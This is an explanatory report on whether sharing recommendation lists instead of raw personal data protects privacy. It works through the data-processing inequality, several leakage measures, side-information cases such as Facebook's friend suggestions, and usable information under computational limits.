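# Does sharing recommendations instead of raw personal data protect privacy?

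## The proposal to share recommendations instead of personal data

Online shops, video sites and news feeds choose what to show each person by studying records of what that person has bought, watched or clicked. A new service has no such records, so it must either ask people for them or begin with poor suggestions. Some researchers have proposed that people instead give the new service the recommendations another service has made for them, and withhold the purchases and clicks behind those recommendations. This is appealing because, intuitively, anything computed from personal data can reveal no more than the data itself. Whether it protects privacy depends on what a recommendation reveals about the person, which in turn depends on how services produce recommendations.

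### What a recommender takes in and puts out

The usual starting point is a table with a row for each person and a column for each item. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, give a small example with ratings from one to five:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | ? | ? |
| Person 2 | | 4 | 3 | | 5 |
| Person 3 | | 1 | 3 | 1 | |
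| Person 4 | 4 | | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Person 5 | 3 | | 3 | 2 | |

The recommender estimates the missing entries in a person's row and shows that person the items with the highest estimates, usually as a ranked list of fixed length. Star ratings are *explicit* feedback. Most services use *implicit* feedback, such as a purchase or a view, where the table holds a 1 if the person interacted with the item and is blank otherwise. Implicit feedback is noisier, since people buy things they turn out to dislike.

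*Collaborative filtering* fills the gaps by drawing on other people's rows. The phrase became popular with Tapestry, an email filter that researchers at Xerox PARC built in 1992, and two years later the GroupLens system automated the idea for news by finding each reader's like-minded "neighbours". The standard calculation is a weighted average:

estimate for person u and item i = Σ w(u,v) × r(v,i) / Σ |w(u,v)|

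Here r(v,i) is the rating that neighbour v gave the item, and w(u,v) measures how similar the rows of u and v are. A common measure is the cosine, which runs from 0 to 1 for rows of ratings like these. In the example, Person 1's similarity is 0.61 to Person 2 and 0.58 to Person 4. Person 2 rated Item 5 at 5 and Person 4 rated it at 3, so the estimate for Person 1 is about 4.0. The same calculation for Item 4 gives about 1.6. The recommender therefore suggests Item 5 to Person 1, whose own history does not include it.

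Content-based filtering uses only one person's record and descriptions of the items, such as a film's genre. Matrix factorisation, popular since the mid-2000s, assigns each person and each item a short list of numbers, chosen so that combining a person's numbers with an item's reproduces the known ratings. Large services mix several methods and then adjust the ranking with business rules, so a list reflects the seller's interests as well as the customer's tastes. The social network X published its feed code in January 2026. According to the trade publication PPC Land, a neural network uses each user's likes, replies and shares to predict engagement and ranks posts by that prediction.

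In this report, *raw data* means the records a service holds about a person, such as purchases, clicks, ratings and profile fields. A *recommendation list* is the set of items a system shows one person. The *source service* is the service that made the list, and the *recipient* is whoever receives it. *Side information* is whatever the source service used besides the person's own records, mainly other people's records and the model it trained on them. A *sensitive attribute* is a fact that someone may want to keep private, such as a health condition or political party preference. *Leakage* is how much better an observer can guess a sensitive attribute after seeing the shared material than before.

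### Groceries and takeout

*Recommending with Recommendations* (Durvasula, Wang and Kominers, 2021) explains the proposal with an example. A grocery delivery service already recommends food well to its customers, and a new takeout service wants to recommend restaurants to the same people. Tastes in groceries and restaurants overlap. Someone who loves pasta buys it at the shop and also goes to Italian restaurants, while someone who is lactose intolerant avoids both milk and ice cream parlours. If customers share their grocery recommendations with the takeout service, it can make sensible suggestions on the first day.

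To do this, the takeout service has to learn how grocery recommendations translate into restaurant choices. It learns this by recommending restaurants to a small "beta group" of early users and recording how they respond. It then applies the translation (linear in the paper's model) to each new customer's grocery recommendations to predict part of that customer's taste in restaurants. It must learn the rest from the customer's own reactions.

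The takeout service receives the best grocery recommendation and a score for how well it suited the customer. Durvasula and colleagues suggest that the service could get the score by asking the customer to rate the recommendation. That rating is itself raw data, though a single number is far less data than a shopping history. The takeout service also continues to record how each customer responds to its own suggestions, so it builds up a history anyway. The proposal therefore reduces the data passed between the companies but does little to limit what the takeout service collects later.

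Durvasula and colleagues hope for three benefits. Services would rely less on sensitive data, new firms could enter a market without a store of user records, and people would get more use out of recommendations that platforms have already computed for them. They call this a middle ground between handing over personal data and putting up with bad suggestions, and write that people could have good recommendations "without giving away any new personal data". The grocer already has the data, but whatever the list reveals about the customer's diet may be new to the takeout company.

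To move their recommendations to a new service, users might run a third-party tool that scrapes them and stores them locally, or let the new service connect directly to the old one's systems. Advertisements are another source, because search engines and social networks choose them using personal data. The Ad Observatory at New York University and the Citizen Browser project of the news organisation The Markup have already logged the advertisements that social media users saw, and Durvasula and colleagues propose using such collections as data for new recommenders.

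Their experiments tested how good the recommendations were. One simulation generated 500 artificial users, 25 of whom joined early, and set the two services to share 90% of the relevant information. After the early phase, the new service's recommendations came much closer to the best available ones than those of a system that learned each user from scratch. The simulation included no attempt to infer anything about a user from the lists. The data were synthetic because a real test would need the same people's behaviour on several services, and the nearest public dataset, from the Chinese site Douban, records feedback only on items that Douban had recommended.

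### The same reasoning in AI assistants

AI agents that act for people across many services have revived the idea, since an agent can plan a better holiday if it knows something about the traveller. Maeda, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *Puda*, built a browser extension that records the pages a person visits and prepares three versions of the record for outside agents. The most detailed is the browsing history with page summaries, the second contains keywords that a language model extracted from the pages, and the least detailed contains only labels from a fixed list of categories. The user chooses which version an agent may have.

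Eight volunteers browsed in character as 20 fictional residents of Japan. A travel-planning agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then proposed trips, and the same model scored them out of five. The average score was 4.32 when the agent had the full browsing history and 4.20 when it had labels from the most detailed tier of categories. Maeda and colleagues report this as 97.2% of the full-history score. That percentage slightly overstates how well the categories work, because an agent that knew only the person's basic profile already scored 3.30. The categories recovered about 88% of the improvement that browsing history brought over the profile.

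The evidence on privacy is weaker, because Maeda and colleagues ranked the three versions by how much detail each one contains and did not measure what an attacker could work out from any of them. The fixed list guarantees that no unexpected proper noun, such as a place name, is included, but it does not limit what the chosen categories together imply about the person. In every test where the agent received any data, it also received the profile, with name, date of birth, gender and address, so the interests would have been linked to an identified person.

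*MobileMem* (2026) applies similar reasoning to phones. The assistant keeps long-term preferences and patterns of behaviour, while individual apps keep the detailed records. The paper calls this more privacy-preserving, although the assistant can still query an app when it needs the detail. *Robust AI Personalization Controls* (Shah, South and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes the Human Context Protocol, which would let people write down their preferences in ordinary language, carry them between AI systems and withdraw access when they liked. This scheme relies less on an argument about derived data, because people decide what to put in the text.

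### Who might learn something

Whether a list is harmless depends on who sees it. The most obvious observer is the recipient. The takeout company sees the list next to a customer account, perhaps with a delivery address, and it holds lists from many other customers whose later behaviour it can watch. Anything an observer already knows from elsewhere is *auxiliary information*, and it can turn a vague hint into a confident guess. *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes the attacker in *attribute inference*, which means guessing a sensitive attribute, as someone with access to the recommendations and possibly some auxiliary information, both of which the recipient has by design.

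Members of the public are a second kind of observer when lists end up in open datasets, as logs of advertisements sometimes do. They have no customer account to consult, but they can try to link an anonymous list to a named person, an attack the same paper also covers. They may also try to find out whether a particular person's data went into a system at all. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems*, survey such attempts and warn that success could expose people's lifestyles. If a service is for people with a particular illness, finding someone's data in its system would suggest that they have that illness.

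Other users of the source service can learn private information even without a sharing scheme, because the service already sends them recommendations. In the table above, Person 1's closest match among people who rated Item 5 is Person 2, who gave Items 2 and 3 the same ratings as Person 1. If the recommender used only that match, its estimate for Person 1 would be exactly 5, which is Person 2's private rating. A user can also create such a match on purpose. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes an attacker who edits their own profile until it partly matches the target's, which makes the system more likely to use the target as a neighbour. Consent does not help much here, because Person 1 may agree to send a list to the takeout service without anyone having asked Person 2.

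### None, ambiguous, or no more

Durvasula and colleagues make three claims about privacy that are easy to confuse. In the abstract, they write that recommendations "contain no sensitive information by nature". Read literally, this means zero leakage, so that seeing the list would not change anyone's guess about any sensitive attribute. One measured counterexample would refute this, and the grocery example already looks like one. The list helps predict that a customer will avoid ice cream parlours because it reflects that the customer avoids milk, and people who avoid milk are presumably more likely than others to be lactose intolerant. Elsewhere, Durvasula and colleagues are more guarded. They write that new recommendations avoid sensitive data only "to the extent that the source task abstracts from sensitive data", and they concede in a footnote that advertisements can amount to "a fairly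 complete profile of a person".

Durvasula and colleagues also make a weaker claim, that a list can convey a useful preference without directly revealing the reason for it. A customer's list might be free of dairy because of lactose intolerance or because the customer dislikes milk. That is true, but an ambiguous list can still reveal a lot. Suppose that 20 of 100 customers are lactose intolerant and 15 of those 20 receive dairy-free lists. Another 10 customers receive dairy-free lists because they dislike milk. Without seeing a customer's list, an observer who knows these figures would estimate a 20% chance that the customer is intolerant. A dairy-free list raises that chance to 15 in 25, or 60%, and a list that includes dairy lowers it to 5 in 75, or about 7%. Experiments are needed to measure how much real lists reveal, and the results will depend on the attribute, the service and what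 else the observer knows.

The remaining claim is that recommendations contain "(weakly) less" private information than the data they came from. In mathematics, "weakly less" means "less or the same", so the claim would hold even for a list that gave away everything. Comparing the list with the raw data is right for someone who would otherwise have handed over their shopping history, but it offers no reassurance to someone who would otherwise have told the takeout service nothing. Unlike the other two claims, this one needs no experiment, because it follows from a theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, provided that the list comes only from that person's data. The example in the table above does not meet this condition, because Person 1's estimate for Item 5 came from the ratings of Persons 2 and 4, which Person 1 had never seen.

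## What the data-processing inequality proves

The data-processing inequality compares how much someone can learn about a person from raw data with how much they can learn from something computed from that data. The amount learned is usually measured by mutual information, which the mathematician Claude Shannon analysed in his 1948 theory of communication.

### Measuring what an observer learns

Shannon's theory starts from uncertainty. Let S be a sensitive attribute, such as whether a customer is lactose intolerant. The *entropy* of S measures how uncertain an observer is about it:

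H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

The sum runs over every value s that S could take, and p(s) is the probability the observer assigns to s. With base-two logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that always lands heads has 0 bits, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits.

In *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, Chodrow (2019) uses a deck of cards to show how learning one fact can reduce uncertainty about another. The four suits are equally likely, so the suit of a drawn card has an entropy of 2 bits. Learning that the card is red leaves two possible suits, or 1 bit of entropy, so it removes 1 bit of uncertainty about the suit. Learning that the card is a seven removes none, because all four suits have a seven.

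*Mutual information* is the average amount of uncertainty removed. If Y is the thing the observer sees, then

I(S;Y) = H(S) − H(S|Y), where H(S|Y) = Σ p(y) H(S|Y=y)

H(S|Y=y) is the uncertainty about S that remains after the observer sees a particular value y, and H(S|Y) is the average of this uncertainty over all values of Y, weighted by how often each occurs. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when S and Y are statistically independent.

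Mutual information can also be read as the average amount by which seeing Y improves a forecast of S. Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each possible value of S and receives a penalty of −log₂ of the probability they gave to the true one. If they know the right probabilities, their average penalty is H(S) before seeing Y and H(S|Y) afterwards, and mutual information is the reduction. In *Privacy Against Statistical Inference*, du Pin Calmon and Fawaz (2012) used this penalty to measure the privacy risk to someone who releases data to a service such as a recommender, and they called the average reduction the average information leakage.

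### The theorem and its proof

Let X be the customer's raw data and Y the recommendation. The theorem applies when S affects Y only through X, a condition that information theorists write as S → X → Y. Under this condition, someone who already knows the raw data would not change their estimate of S on seeing the recommendation. A recommender that applies a fixed rule to the customer's basket meets the condition. So does one that makes some random choices, as long as the randomness has nothing to do with S. The theorem is then

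I(S;Y) ≤ I(S;X)

The proof adds up the information in X and Y together in two different orders. An observer who sees the recommendation and then the raw data learns I(S;Y), plus whatever the raw data adds for someone who knows the recommendation, written I(S;X|Y). An observer who sees them in the opposite order must end up with the same total:

I(S;X,Y) = I(S;Y) + I(S;X|Y)

I(S;X,Y) = I(S;X) + I(S;Y|X)

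The last term, I(S;Y|X), is what the recommendation adds for someone who already has the raw data. The condition S → X → Y makes it zero. Setting the two totals equal gives

I(S;Y) = I(S;X) − I(S;X|Y)

Since I(S;X|Y) cannot be negative, I(S;Y) cannot be larger than I(S;X).

The same conclusion follows without logarithms. Anyone who has the raw data and the recommender can produce the recommendation themselves. If the recommender makes random choices, they can produce one with the same probabilities. They can then apply any method of guessing S from the recommendation, and it will succeed just as often as it would for someone who has only the recommendation. The raw data may also allow better methods.

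This argument assumes a very capable observer. In their version of the setting, du Pin Calmon and Fawaz assume that the observer knows the statistical relationship between the private attribute and the data, knows the rule that turns data into output, and has unlimited computing power. A takeout company that received someone's grocery history would not normally have the grocer's recommender too. The condition S → X → Y can also fail when other customers' purchases affect the list. The example below leaves out both complications.

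### A worked example

Suppose half of a grocer's customers are lactose intolerant. An intolerant customer's basket contains no dairy with probability 0.9, and any other customer's with probability 0.2. Out of 1,000 customers, 450 of the 500 intolerant ones have dairy-free baskets, as do 100 of the other 500. An observer who sees a dairy-free basket should put the chance that the customer is intolerant at 450 in 550, or 82%. If the basket contains dairy, the chance is 50 in 450, or 11%.

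Before seeing the basket, the observer has 1 bit of uncertainty. A dairy-free basket reduces it to 0.684 bits and a basket with dairy reduces it to 0.503 bits. The average, weighted by how often each kind of basket occurs, is 0.55 × 0.684 + 0.45 × 0.503, or about 0.603 bits. The basket therefore carries 1 − 0.603 = 0.397 bits of information about the condition.

Now suppose the grocer recommends oat milk to everyone whose basket has no dairy and cheese to everyone else. The recommendation sorts customers into the same two groups as the basket did, so it also carries 0.397 bits.

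The grocer could make the recommendation less revealing by swapping oat milk and cheese for a random 10% of customers. The grocer would then recommend oat milk to 410 intolerant customers and 130 others, so seeing that recommendation would raise the chance that a customer is intolerant from 50% to 410 in 540, or about 76%. The recommendation would then carry about 0.242 bits of information about intolerance.

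| What the observer sees | Information about the condition | Chance of intolerance after a dairy-free basket or an oat milk recommendation | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 50% | 50% |
| The basket | 0.397 bits | 82% | 85% |
| The recommendation | 0.397 bits | 82% | 85% |
| The recommendation with 10% swapped | 0.242 bits | 76% | 78% |

The last column shows how often an observer is right if they always guess the more likely answer. Random swaps remove almost 40% of the information, measured in bits, but the observer's success rate only falls from 85% to 78%. The 0.155 bits removed are the term I(S;X|Y) from the proof, which is the information the basket would add for someone who had seen only the blurred recommendation. For this reduction, the grocer has to send the wrong suggestion to 100 of its 1,000 customers.

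### When "no more" means "exactly as much"

The proof also shows that a recommendation leaks as much about S as the raw data when I(S;X|Y) is zero, meaning that someone who has the recommendation could learn nothing more about S from the raw data. This can happen even if the recommendation leaves out nearly everything else. A receipt lists dozens of products, with brands, prices and times, but if the odds of lactose intolerance depend only on whether it includes dairy, the recommendation "oat milk" reveals as much about the condition as the whole receipt.

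Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, worked on the opposite problem of designing a release that reveals little about S. Their method starts by releasing the data unchanged, then merges pairs of values so that the recipient can't tell them apart. At each step it picks the merger that removes the most information about S, and it stops when any further merger would leave too little information about the data as a whole. Merging two values removes information about S only if they imply different odds of S, as a dairy-free receipt and one full of cheese do.

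A recommender also merges values, since many different receipts lead to the same suggestion, but its designers choose which values to merge for a different purpose. They want to distinguish customers who will buy different things. If a health condition changes what people buy, a good recommender will tend to separate people who have it from those who don't.

In the model behind the original proposal, Durvasula and colleagues represent a person's data as a long list of numbers and assume that the grocer's task depends on certain weighted combinations of them. The best grocery recommendation shows the relative sizes of these combinations, and the score shows their overall scale. They assume that the two together recover the combinations exactly. If one combination measured how strictly a person avoids dairy, an observer who knew the grocer's weights would learn that value in full.

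The theorem applies to each sensitive attribute separately, and for some of them a recommendation reveals much less than the raw data. For example, purchase times might reveal which evenings a customer is away from home. An oat milk recommendation that depends only on dairy reveals nothing about those evenings, though it still reveals something about the customer's diet.

### What an average hides

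Because mutual information is an average, it can be small even when some people are completely exposed. Suppose again that half of 1,000 customers are lactose intolerant. This time the grocer's recommendations are unrelated to diet, except that it recommends lactase tablets, which help people digest dairy, to ten customers who have bought them before. All ten are intolerant. An observer who knows this rule becomes certain about each of them, but the mutual information is only about 0.01 bits, roughly a fortieth of the basket's figure in the earlier example.

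du Pin Calmon and Fawaz proposed a second measure for such cases, the *maximum information leakage*, which is the reduction in entropy after the single most revealing output. For the tablets it is 1 bit, which is all the uncertainty there was.

Entropy can mislead even when applied to one output. The following medical example is adapted from a case in Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*. An observer believes that a customer has a 7 in 8 chance of being healthy and a 1 in 16 chance of having each of two illnesses. The observer then sees the customer receive a recommendation that goes only to people with one of the two illnesses. The entropy of the observer's belief rises from 0.67 bits to 1 bit, because the observer was fairly sure that the customer was healthy and now has to choose between two equally likely illnesses.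 By this measure the recommendation leaked a negative amount, although the observer has learned that the customer is ill.

Averages can also rank two leaks in the wrong order. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, give an example by the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith in which the secret is a random 64-bit number. One program reveals the whole number if it is a multiple of 8 and otherwise reveals only that it is not. Another program always reveals the first 9 bits. The mutual information is about 8.2 bits for the first program and 9 bits for the second, so the first looks slightly safer. But an attacker who sees the first program's output can guess the number correctly at least one time in eight, compared with about one time in 36 quadrillion for the second.

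A small average does still limit what an observer can gain overall. Makhdoumi and colleagues proved a bound for any observer whose losses from a wrong belief cannot exceed some maximum L. On average, seeing Y reduces that observer's losses by no more than

2√2 × L × √I(S;Y)

with the mutual information in natural units, where 1 bit is about 0.69. For someone trying to guess S, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so L is 1. At 0.01 bits, the bound allows the success rate to rise by up to 24 percentage points. This is loose, because for an attribute that half of people have, the most it can really rise at 0.01 bits is about 6 points. In the lactase example it rises by a single point, from 50% to 51%, and the ten exposed customers account for half of that rise.

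### Other measures that obey the same rule

The argument about running the recommender yourself does not depend on mutual information, so other measures of leakage should obey the same inequality, and many do. The simplest is the chance of guessing S correctly in one try. According to Soares and colleagues, processing cannot increase this chance, either on average or for the most revealing output. *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) proved that maximum information leakage also obeys the inequality.

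Issa and colleagues introduced *maximal leakage* for cases where nobody knows what an attacker wants to find out. It is the largest factor by which an observation can multiply the chance of guessing any fact that depends on the secret, expressed in bits. In the dairy example, the basket raises the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 85%, a factor of 1.7 or about 0.77 bits. The blurred recommendation raises it to 78%, a factor of 1.56 or about 0.64 bits, so processing has again reduced the leak. Both figures are well above the corresponding mutual information, 0.397 and 0.242 bits, and Issa and colleagues proved that mutual information never exceeds maximal leakage. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2022) extended the measure to single outputs, so that a service can limit how much each possible recommendation reveals.

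Differential privacy guarantees that changing one person's record alters the chance of any output by at most a fixed factor. *Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy* (2022) explains that this guarantee also holds, at the same strength, for anything computed from a differentially private release. A grocer could add noise to its records once and compute any number of recommendations from the noisy version without weakening the protection, provided it never used the original records again.

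A differentially private release can still have high mutual information with the secret. du Pin Calmon and Fawaz showed this with a noisy count of how many people in a database have some property. In their example, the records are so closely related that the true count is always a multiple of some large number, as it would be if people came in large groups whose members all had the property or all lacked it. The noise is large enough to hide one person but too small to hide a group, so an observer can usually recover the true count by rounding the noisy count to the nearest possible value. With enough people in the database, the mutual information can exceed any number of bits.

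Some guarantees that sound similar can stop holding when the output is processed. *Information Leakage Envelopes* (2026) describes a system that holds a secret with four equally likely values. Nine times in ten, its output raises an observer's probability for any value from 25% to at most 28%. The rest of the time, it reveals the secret completely. Under a guarantee that disregards the worst 10% of cases, this system would look nearly harmless. Anyone who receives the outputs could relabel a few of the harmless ones as revealing ones. The revealing label would then appear slightly more than 10% of the time, too often to be disregarded, and the measured leak would jump almost to full disclosure. The observer learns nothing new from the relabelling. The guarantee was already weak because it left out the people whose secrets the system revealed.

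The rule also describes a system's average performance over many uses, and extra processing can still help an attacker in a single use. Soares and colleagues imagine a health database that answers yes or no to whether it contains a case of some disease. It gives the true answer two times in three and the wrong one otherwise. A second step then changes half of the yes answers to no. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the second step reduces an attacker's chance of guessing the truth from 67% to 58%. But suppose the true answer is no, the first step changes it to yes, and the second changes it back. An attacker who saw the intermediate answer would have guessed wrongly, while one who sees the final answer guesses correctly.

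Mutual information also satisfies I(S;Y) ≤ I(X;Y) under S → X → Y, so a recommendation cannot reveal more bits about a health condition than about the shopping history as a whole. A limit on what a list reveals about the history would therefore also limit what it reveals about every attribute behind that history. *Tunable Measures for Information Leakage and Applications to Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs* (2018) calls this bound the linkage inequality and notes that neither the chance of a correct guess nor differential privacy satisfies it.

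Suppose a customer has one of 1,000 equally likely shopping histories, 500 of which belong to people with a health condition. A recommendation that depends only on the condition raises an attacker's chance of guessing the exact history from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, but it raises the chance of guessing the condition from 50% to 100%. An experiment in which attackers failed to reconstruct customers' shopping histories would therefore be weak evidence that the customers' health was private.

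## When a recommendation tells the recipient more than the raw data would

A recommendation can reveal more about a customer than the customer's own purchases do, without contradicting the data-processing inequality. This happens when the recommender uses other people's records that contain facts about the customer, or when it infers something from the purchases that the recipient could not have inferred.

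### A partner's shopping

Suppose 1,000 of a grocer's customers live with a partner, and 100 of them are expecting a baby. Let S be whether a customer is expecting and X the customer's own purchases. These customers buy bread and coffee in the same way whether or not they are expecting, so the mutual information I(S;X) is 0. An observer with a customer's full purchase history can only say that there is a 10% chance the customer is expecting.

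The partners shop at the same grocer, which links accounts that share an address. Of the 100 customers who are expecting, 80 have a partner who has bought folic acid, a supplement that doctors recommend in early pregnancy. Of the other 900, 45 have a partner who bought it for unrelated reasons. The grocer recommends nappies to all 125 customers whose partner has bought folic acid. Since 80 of them are expecting, an observer who sees the recommendation should put the chance that the customer is expecting at 64%. For a customer who doesn't get it, the chance is 20 in 875, or about 2%. On average, the observer's uncertainty falls from 0.469 bits to 0.255 bits, so I(S;Y) is about 0.214 bits.

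The proof of the inequality needed I(S;Y|X) to be zero, and here it is 0.214 bits. The theorem applies again once the raw data includes everything the recommender used. If Z is the partner's purchases and any other side information, then

I(S;Y) ≤ I(S;X,Z) = I(S;X) + I(S;Z|X)

I(S;Z|X) is how much someone who already had the customer's purchases would learn about S from the side information. A recommendation can leak more about S than those purchases do, but by at most this amount.

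A customer who shares recommendations instead of purchases is probably thinking only of X. The theorem compares the recommendations with X and Z together, but the customer never had Z and so could not have shared it.

Much side information doesn't cause this problem. If a model has learned from strangers that coffee drinkers like biscuits, and it recommends biscuits to a coffee drinker, anyone with the basket and the model could have predicted the recommendation. It may expose something about the strangers, but it adds nothing about the coffee drinker. The condition S → X → Y fails only when the side information is connected to the particular person, as the records of partners, relatives and friends usually are. A trained model can also be connected to a person if that person's data went into it. Mo, Borovykh and colleagues (2021) note in *Quantifying and Localizing Usable Information Leakage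 from Neural Network Gradients* that applying the inequality to the layers of a neural network implicitly assumes the weights hold no prior information about the particular input.

### Friend suggestions

The best-documented cases come from social networks, where the recommended item is a relationship. In one case, three people without Facebook accounts complained to Canada's privacy commissioner after receiving emails that invited them to join. Each email came on behalf of a Facebook user they knew and included the names and photos of other users they appeared to know. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, in *Facebook didn't get non-members' consent to use email addresses to suggest friends* (2012), judged this picture of their social connections relatively accurate on the whole.

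The complainants suspected that Facebook had accessed their address books. The Commissioner's office found no evidence of this, according to its press release *Facebook shows improvement in some areas*. LawNow's *The Complexities of Privacy and Social Networking Sites* reports Facebook's explanation that an algorithm looked for users who had imported the person's email address, sent the person an invitation, invited them to an event or tagged them. If S is the people a complainant knows, then X was empty, and everything accurate in the list came from side information.

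Facebook responded by removing the suggestions from its first invitation and keeping them for later reminders. According to Mondaq's *Canada's Privacy Commissioner Releases Findings Regarding Facebook's Suggested Friends Feature*, it also added a prominent unsubscribe button and an explanation of how it generates suggestions. The Commissioner accepted this opt-out approach, so people who did nothing could still receive suggestions that drew on other people's address books.

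One signal behind a Facebook member's friend suggestions is whether the suggested person has uploaded the member's contact details, according to Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system* (updated December 2024). In Marketplace's *Why Facebook thinks you know these random people* (2018), the journalist Kashmir Hill described phone numbers, email addresses and notes from friends' phones as "silently and invisibly layered on top of your profile". She told PBS, in *How Facebook uses a hidden feature to share your information with advertisers*, that people can't protect themselves against this because the information is in other people's contact books. Someone who withheld their own contacts but shared their friend suggestions would pass on some of what those books contain.

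In 2016 Hill wrote about a psychiatrist she called Lisa, whose patients began to appear among her suggested friends on Facebook (Fortune, 2016). According to Hill's headline, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Facebook's Friend Suggestion Feature Recommends Patients of Psychiatrist to Each Other*, Facebook had also recommended the patients to one another. Lisa blamed location data. Hill suspected Lisa's mobile number, which Lisa had given to Facebook and which her patients might have had in their phones. If Hill was right, Facebook made the link by combining several people's contacts, and no patient needed to have another patient's name in their phone. But patient confidentiality prevented both Hill and Facebook from investigating (Sophos News, 2016), so nobody established the cause.

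The following year, Facebook suggested a woman in Ohio to Hill herself, though they had no friends in common. The woman's surname was Porter, the same as that of Hill's biological grandfather, who had abandoned her father as a baby and whom Hill had never met. Facebook did not explain the suggestion, according to the headline of Hill's article, *Facebook Figured Out My Family Secrets, And It Won't Tell Me How*, which Slashdot carried. Stories like these are evidence that side information can expose relationships, but they don't measure how often it does. They are a biased sample, because people remember an uncanny suggestion and forget the dozens that meant nothing.

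### What a recipient can use

In the example of the expectant couple, the grocer's advantage was access to another person's records. A grocer can also be more skilled or have seen many more customers. Mutual information doesn't capture these advantages because it is defined for an observer who draws every conclusion the data supports. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure for observers who can't draw them all.

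They begin with a *predictive family*, written V, which is the set of models the observer can use. It might contain every logistic regression, or every neural network of a certain size. Each model f in the family turns what the observer sees, y, into a probability for each possible value of S. The observer pays the same logarithmic penalty as before, and the uncertainty that remains is the average penalty of the best model in the family:

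H_V(S|Y) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[y](s)

H_V(S) is the same quantity for an observer who sees nothing. *Usable information*, which Xu and colleagues call predictive V-information, is the difference:

I_V(Y→S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|Y)

The definition always lets the observer ignore y, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

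Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encryption. Suppose someone intercepts a message encrypted with a public key. With unlimited computing power they could recover the text, so the encrypted message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the original does. But a program that can only read ordinary language gets almost no usable information from the message until someone decrypts it. In this sense computation can "create usable information". Decryption adds no new facts about the sender's plans, but it does a computation that the program could not do itself.

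### The exclusive-or example

A recommender can do the same for a company that receives its recommendations. Suppose that half of a grocer's customers buy bread, half buy eggs, and the two purchases are independent, so all four combinations are equally common. Suppose also that a sensitive attribute S is the *exclusive-or* of the two purchases, meaning that customers have it if they buy exactly one of the products and lack it if they buy both or neither. Real attributes are less tidy, but this example keeps the arithmetic easy. The grocer recommends jam to customers who buy exactly one of the two products and tea to everyone else.

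| Bread | Eggs | Has the attribute | Best forecast from the purchases | Recommendation | Best forecast from the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 50% | Tea | near 0% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 50% | Jam | near 100% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 50% | Jam | near 100% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 50% | Tea | near 0% |

The forecasts in the table come from *logistic regression*, a standard method that gives each input a weight and adds the weights up:

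log-odds of S = a + b × bread + c × eggs

No choice of weights gets all four rows right. The two middle rows require a + b and a + c to be positive, so 2a + b + c must be positive. The top and bottom rows require a and a + b + c to be negative, so 2a + b + c must be negative. Half of bread buyers, half of egg buyers and half of all customers have the attribute, so logistic regression does best by giving both products a weight of zero. It then forecasts 50% for everyone, and the purchase data gives it 0 bits of usable information.

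Given the recommendation, logistic regression needs only one input, which is 1 for jam and 0 for tea. With a large enough weight, its forecasts can be arbitrarily close to certain, so the usable information is 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit for both the recommendation and the raw data.

A recommender can have this effect without being designed to calculate an exclusive-or. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) describe data in four clusters, one in each quadrant of a graph, where opposite quadrants share the same value of a protected attribute. They assume that logistic regression learns nothing about the attribute from the coordinates. They then add an ordinary classifier that scores each of four labels with a weighted sum of the coordinates and picks the label with the highest score. That label identifies the quadrant, so logistic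 regression can recover the attribute completely from the label.

Matrix factorisation chooses a top item in much the same way. Suppose each customer has two numbers, one for bread and one for eggs, with +1 for bought and −1 for not bought, and four items have the numbers (1,1), (−1,1), (−1,−1) and (1,−1). An item's score is the customer's bread number times the item's first number, plus the customer's egg number times the item's second. Someone who buys bread but not eggs has the numbers (1,−1), so the four items score 0, −2, 0 and 2, and the recommender suggests the fourth. Each combination of purchases leads to a different item, and two of the four items go only to people with the attribute.

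### How long the advantage lasts

The recipient in this example uses a very limited model. If it adds one more input to its logistic regression, equal to 1 when the customer buys both products and 0 otherwise, it can learn the bit exactly from the purchases, because the exclusive-or equals bread + eggs − 2 × both. A small decision tree could also learn it.

Finding the right pair of products isn't hard either. Suppose the two products are among 10,000, and each customer has an even chance of buying each one, independently of the others. A recipient that knows the attribute for 40 customers, perhaps because they mentioned it in an order, can check all of the roughly 50 million pairs against them. A wrong pair has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of fitting all 40, so almost certainly only the right pair will fit, and an ordinary computer can run the search in seconds. Real purchases are only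 loosely related to attributes, so the recipient would need to know the attribute for more customers, which a large company may well know.

There is also a ceiling on what processing can achieve. Provided the recipient's models can at least learn how common the attribute is, the usable information in a recommendation can't exceed its mutual information with S. If the recommendation depends only on the customer's own records, the ordinary inequality then gives

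I_V(Y→S) ≤ I(S;Y) ≤ I(S;X)

A recommendation can tell a weak recipient more than the raw data would, but never more than a strong recipient would learn from the raw data.

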